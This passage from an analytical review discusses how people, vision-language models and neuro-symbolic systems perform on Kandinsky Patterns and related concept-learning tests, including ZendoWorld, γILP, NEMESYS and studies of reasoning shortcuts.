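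The best evidence on learning by interaction comes from a game. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), the player sees one scene that obeys a hidden rule and one that does not, then designs new scenes and predicts whether they obey it. A player who predicts correctly may guess the rule. If the guess is wrong, the player is shown a counterfactual scene that obeys either the guessed rule or the true one, but not both. On six games, people won 73.3% of their plays and an agent based on GPT-5 mini won 40%. Across all 22 games, the agent won 44.5%. Replacing the images with exact written descriptions raised this to 57.6%, so poor vision explained only part of its failures.

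The same experiment gives the clearest support for the argument's conclusion. The agent that predicted labels best got 75.2% right but won only 13.6% of the games. People got 53.9% right, barely above chance, but won far more often. This is probably because an experiment is useful when the player can't predict its result. The vision-language agents mostly proposed scenes that taught them almost nothing, and randomly chosen scenes were more informative.

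Newer models did not change this picture much in *Playing ZendoWorld*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro won 45.5% of the 22 games and Claude Opus 4.8 won 18.2%. All these scores probably understate what the best systems can now do, because stronger models have appeared since and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a year old when its Bongard result came out.

### Accuracy and human-like perception

A system can also match people's accuracy while processing images differently. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on tasks related to two Gestalt principles, similarity and closure. In one task, the models had to name an object from its filled silhouette. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the ten human observers, but only four of those made errors that matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

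Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same images right and wrong more often than their accuracy alone would produce:

*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often they are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often they would be if their errors were unrelated. Suppose people are right on 75% of images and a model on 90%. With unrelated errors, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of images. If they actually agree on 79%, *κ* is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3. Athreya and Malladi compared each model's *κ* with the average between pairs of people. The other 30 models that beat human accuracy all fell below that average, with a median *κ* at 78% of it.

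Making different errors from people is not evidence that a model lacks concepts. A model that recognises more silhouettes than people do may have a good concept of each object, and Müller and Holzinger wanted to contrast human and machine learning, not to make machines imitate people. The result is more relevant to causability, because a doctor will find it harder to anticipate a system's mistakes if it fails on different images from those a colleague would get wrong.

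The silhouettes also differ from the Gestalt concepts in Kandinsky Patterns, because a filled silhouette has an unbroken outline and a ring of small squares does not. The other three tasks concern similarity, and the models' rankings on the four tasks agreed only weakly. A model's score on silhouettes therefore does not reliably predict whether it would recognise the ring.

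## How machine learning systems have done on the patterns

Other researchers have responded to Kandinsky Patterns mainly by using them. Most of these researchers build neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network that perceives objects with a component that reasons with explicit rules. The patterns suit this work because their objects are easy to detect and their rules are easy to write in logic. None of the studies discussed here criticises the patterns directly, but several had to change the task, and their results reveal weaknesses that Müller and Holzinger did not discuss.

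### A system that receives the rule

An early example is the Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoner, which Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, tested on six patterns. Suppose that it receives a figure from the two-pairs pattern, with a red triangle, a yellow triangle and two blue circles. It takes four steps (the probabilities here are only illustrative):

1. YOLO, a neural network for detecting objects, finds the four shapes. It describes each with eight numbers: three probabilities for colour, three for shape, and two coordinates.
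2. A converter turns these numbers into facts with probabilities, such as "object 1 is a triangle" (0.98) and "object 2 is a triangle" (0.96). For a relation such as "close by", a small learned function computes the probability from the distance between two objects.
3. The reasoner applies rules to the facts. One rule makes two objects a same-shape pair if both have the same shape. The reasoner multiplies the probabilities of the conditions, so the triangles form such a pair with probability 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 0.94. Further rules compare colours and combine the pairs.
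4. After a fixed number of rounds, the system reads off the probability that the figure belongs to the pattern.

Often a rule can succeed in several ways, because different objects can fill its places. The reasoner combines the alternatives with a smooth version of "or":

softor(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>) = *γ* log Σ exp(*x*<sub>i</sub> / *γ*)

For a small *γ* this is close to the largest of the values. Because every step is smooth, training could in principle trace an error in the answer back to the rule weights and adjust them, but Shindo and colleagues left that to future work. In their experiments, they write, "The correct rules are given". The accuracies therefore measure how well the system perceives objects and applies a rule, but not whether it can learn a concept. This matters especially for nine circles, because finding the rule was part of Müller and Holzinger's challenge.

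Ye, Shindo and colleagues (2022) presented a successor called NEMESYS in *Neural Meta-Symbolic Reasoning and Learning*. It treats the rules themselves as data to reason about, and it can output its answer with a proof tree of the facts and rules that led to it. For the example above, a proof could identify the two triangles and show that they differ in colour, which a heatmap cannot do. But the proof shows only how the system applied a rule that somebody had given it.

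The table gives the test accuracies, in per cent, from the NEMESYS paper. ResNet50 is a standard network for classifying images. The other baseline passes YOLO's output to a small neural network instead of a reasoner.

| Pattern | ResNet50 | YOLO and small network | NEMESYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 50.81 | 98.07 | 100 |
| Three pairs | 51.65 | 91.27 | 100 |
| Close by | 54.53 | 91.40 | 100 |
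| Red triangle | 57.19 | 78.37 | 95.6 |
| Line and pair | 51.86 | 66.19 | 100 |
| Nine circles | 50.76 | 50.76 | 95.2 |

NEMESYS matched the Forward Reasoner's test score on every pattern. Ye and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier work, so the two papers count as one test of the neural networks.

### What the neural networks lacked

ResNet50 classified every training figure correctly but did little better than guessing on new ones, because it had memorised the training figures. This result is weaker evidence than it seems that statistical learning does not reach concepts. YOLO and the small network are also neural networks that learn statistically, and together they scored 98.07% on two pairs without being given the rule (middle column).

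They did have an object detector, YOLO, which Shindo and colleagues had already trained on 15,000 random figures with a label and a box for each object. ResNet50 had no such training. NEMESYS had both the detector and the rule, so the three systems started with very different amounts of help.

Subtracting the columns shows roughly how much each kind of help improved the score. On two pairs, the detector added 47 percentage points and the rule with its reasoner only 2. On "line and pair", the detector added 14 points and the rule 34. On nine circles, the detector added nothing and the rule added 44. Both baselines scored 50.76% on nine circles, probably because each gave the same answer to every figure.

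A neural network that is given already detected objects can learn a simple relation between them from examples, but this network failed as the relations became more complicated. Its overall accuracy of 98.07% does not show how well it did on figures that almost fit the rule. A study comparing ways of learning concepts would have to give each system the same object detector and let each one find the rule for itself.

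### Learning a rule from thirty images

Later systems did learn rules. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) introduced NEUMANN and compared how accurately and quickly it and another neuro-symbolic system learned rules on Kandinsky Patterns. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, went further by withholding the objects' labels too. They consider such labels a leak of information, because a system that receives them doesn't have to work out what the symbols in its rules stand for.

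The system γILP cuts every object out of the grey background and uses a pre-trained network to turn each into a list of numbers. It then groups similar objects into clusters and learns which clusters, or pairs of clusters, distinguish the figures that belong to the pattern. At this stage, the rules refer to clusters only by placeholder names, as in "the figure has an object from cluster T". Finally, a language model describes what the objects in the cluster share, for example "shape in square, color in red".

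Gao and colleagues used three patterns: "two pairs", "at least one red object", and "at least one triangle". Each pattern had 30 training images and 30 test images, half of which belonged to the pattern. They ran each experiment ten times and reported the highest accuracy, shown here as a percentage. ViT and VAE are networks that encode images. RIPPER and C4.5 are rule learners from the 1990s, and they received the same kind of clusters as γILP.

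| System | Two pairs | One red | One triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ViT | 63 | 80 | 90 |
| YOLO and small network | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 56 | 31 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 52 | 40 |
| o3 | 50 | 63 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 38 | 78 |
| γILP with VAE | 64 | 77 | 77 |
| γILP with ViT | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| RIPPER with ViT | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| C4.5 with ViT | 65 | 100 | 100 |

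Reporting the best of ten runs inflates every system's score. Random guessing on 30 balanced images would give a best-of-ten score of about 64% on average, and most scores in the two-pairs column are no better than that. Even γILP's 75% is only modest evidence of performance above chance, since guessing would get at least 22 of the 30 images right in at least one of ten runs about 8% of the time. Several figures, including the 75% and GPT-5's 38%, do not correspond to a whole number of images out of 30, so some of them must come from a different test size or from averaging.

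The perfect scores on the two easy patterns are more convincing, but RIPPER and C4.5 also reached 100% with the ViT encoder, and γILP fell to 77% with the VAE. Most of the success therefore seems to come from an encoder that already separates colours and shapes well. γILP adds a rule that people can read more easily.

On the two-pairs pattern, γILP's final rule was "two objects share a shape but differ in colour". This is half of the ground truth, because it leaves out the second pair. Gao and colleagues point out that the rule still covers every member of the pattern.

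### The rules that language models proposed

Gao and colleagues also asked the language models to state the rule. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct rules for "one red" and "one triangle" but failed on "two pairs". GPT-5 proposed that a figure belongs if it has an even number of triangles, and Gemini proposed an even number of every shape and at least two colours. o3 proposed that all objects have the same colour, which is never true of a figure in the pattern.

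Of the same 6,561 assignments as before, 828 fit the two-pairs rule. To show how wrong each rule is, the table gives the number of all 6,561 assignments that the rule admits and its accuracy on two balanced tests. In one test the non-members are random figures, and in the other they are near misses, which have two same-shape pairs but the wrong colours.

| Proposed rule | Source | Admits | Random non-members | Near misses | Reported accuracy |
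|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of triangles | GPT-5 | 3,321 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Even number of each shape, at least two colours | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,638 | 92.9% | 53.6% | 46% |
| All objects the same colour | o3 | 243 | 47.9% | 46.4% | 50% |
| A pair with the same shape but different colours | γILP with ViT | 5,202 | 61.9% | 59.8% | 75% |

Gao and colleagues write that GPT-5's rule has low precision and low recall, meaning that it admits many non-members and misses many members. Its precision is low, as only a quarter of the assignments it admits are members. But its recall cannot be low for figures with four objects. If the objects form two same-shape pairs, the number of triangles is 0, 2 or 4, so the rule misses none of the 828 members. The low recall may describe how GPT-5 labelled the test images rather than its rule.

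Gemini's rule was much closer to the correct one than its score of 46% suggests. It covers all 828 members of the pattern, and half of the figures it admits are members. Anyone who applied it carefully to a test with equal numbers of members and random non-members would score about 93%. Gemini must have applied the rule badly, or the test must have contained many near misses, but the accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

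For "one red", GPT-5 stated the rule exactly but classified only 38% of the images correctly. In Müller and Holzinger's terms, it had explained the pattern, but its explanation was not equivalent to its classifications.

Poor vision is one possible cause. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on different puzzles, whose answers are coloured grids. The models' stated rules matched their grids in over 90% of tasks, but when the puzzles were given as images, even the best model made visual errors in nearly half. A model that could not detect red at all would still score about 50% on a balanced test by guessing, so a score of 38% suggests a further problem, such as losing track of which answer belonged to which image.

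GPT-5 came out in 2025, so its failure doesn't show what language models can do now. The nearest evidence on a newer model comes from another test of visual rules, *RuleForge* (2026). When rules combined familiar elements in new ways, GPT-6-Sol picked the right rule from a list 84.09% of the time but stated it correctly in its own words only 5.31% of the time. The low score may partly reflect strict marking, but a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on such rules reached 16.46%, so a higher score was possible.

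### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A system can also have the correct rule and give correct answers while assigning the wrong meanings to the words in the rule. This is called a reasoning shortcut. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) created a variant of Kandinsky Patterns in which reasoning shortcuts happen easily.

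Each example has three images with three objects each. The first two images share a pattern, and the system has to decide whether the third shares it too. The pattern can be that all three objects have the same colour, exactly two do, or all three differ, and likewise for shape. A neural network classifies each object by colour and shape, and a reasoner applies the rule, which the researchers supply. In training, the only feedback is whether the system's final answer was right.

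This rule doesn't depend on what "red" means. A network that swaps the labels "red" and "blue" gets the same answers, because objects that matched before still match. It can also swap colour with shape, labelling red objects "square" and squares "red", because the rule treats the two attributes alike. There are six ways to assign the three colour names, six ways to assign the three shape names, and two ways to decide which attribute is which. That makes 72 vocabularies that give the correct answer for every possible figure, though only one of them labels the objects correctly.

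More training on the answers cannot help, for a reason that Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) set out in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*. Let *c* be the colours and shapes that the network names for an image *x*, and let *f*(*c*) be the answer that the rule derives from them. Training raises the probability of the correct answer *y*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over all *c* with *f*(*c*) = *y*

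Only the total matters. The network gains nothing by moving probability from a wrong description to the right one if both lead to *y*.

The equivalence test does not help either, because all 72 systems accept exactly the same figures. How much confusion a pattern allows depends on its rule. Under the rule "at least one red object", a network can confuse blue with yellow and stay accurate, but it cannot confuse red with blue. The two-pairs rule does not specify a colour or a shape, so it allows any renaming of the colours or of the shapes, but not an exchange of colour with shape. The Forward Reasoner avoided the problem because its detector had learned from labelled objects, which fixed the meaning of its terms. Those labels also made its comparison with ResNet50 unequal.

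Marconato and colleagues developed BEARS to detect shortcuts rather than remove them. It trains several networks to answer correctly while identifying concepts differently from one another. Where their concepts differ, the system reports low confidence, and a person can label those objects first. Starting from ten labelled red squares, a system with BEARS named over 90% of concepts correctly after 50 requests for labels. Without BEARS, concept accuracy levelled off at about 75%, no better than when the system chose objects at random. Answers were highly accurate throughout. The researchers had to simplify the images by cutting out each object in advance because the network performed poorly on whole figures.

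*rsbench*, a collection of tests for shortcuts, includes this task under the name Kand-Logic. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) gave five systems separate F1 scores for their answers and their concepts. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
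| DeepProbLog (neuro-symbolic) | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (neuro-symbolic) | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Concept bottleneck model, with 20 labelled examples | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Plain neural network | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Neural network using CLIP | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The system that scored highest on concepts gave the least accurate answers. DeepProbLog, which has the rule and reasons with it explicitly, named concepts about as accurately as random guessing among three colours and three shapes would. The last two systems have no layer of named concepts, so the researchers had to extract concepts from their internal activity, which they warn adds noise. This makes the concept scores of those two systems less reliable than DeepProbLog's.

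A purely neural system built on CLIP, a network that has learned to match images with captions, achieved an answer score of 0.99 on a fairly complex Kandinsky task without receiving the rule. ResNet50's failure in 2021 therefore does not mean that neural networks in general fail at such tasks.

*rsbench* also includes a program that counts the possible shortcuts before anyone trains a system. For example, if the task is to tell whether an odd number of three bits are 1, there are 24 ways of reading the bits that fit a complete training set and 192 that fit a single example. Designers of Kandinsky Patterns could use such a count to see how far a rule determines the meaning of its terms. KANDY, another benchmark inspired by the patterns, arranges tasks in order of increasing difficulty so that systems can build on what they have learned. Bortolotti and colleagues planned to add a variant of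 KANDY to *rsbench* because the existing version did not allow a systematic study of shortcuts.

The most effective remedy so far is to give the system labelled examples of the concepts. Galván-López and colleagues used one example per concept. Their method makes altered copies of each example and averages the system's internal representations of the copies into a prototype. Among descriptions that lead to the right answer, it then favours those in which the objects lie closest to their prototypes. On Kand-Logic, with 3,000 training scenes, it got about 90% of concepts and 82% of answers right. A 2025 method that also uses prototypes did slightly better, at 91% and 84%, but needs a new training objective for each task.

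A person still gives these systems their rule, but can now state it less formally. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) uses Kand-Logic to test the translation of a task description from ordinary English into logical constraints. The CLIP network ranks above the prototype method on accuracy, even though the prototype method mostly has the right concepts and nobody can confirm that the CLIP network does.
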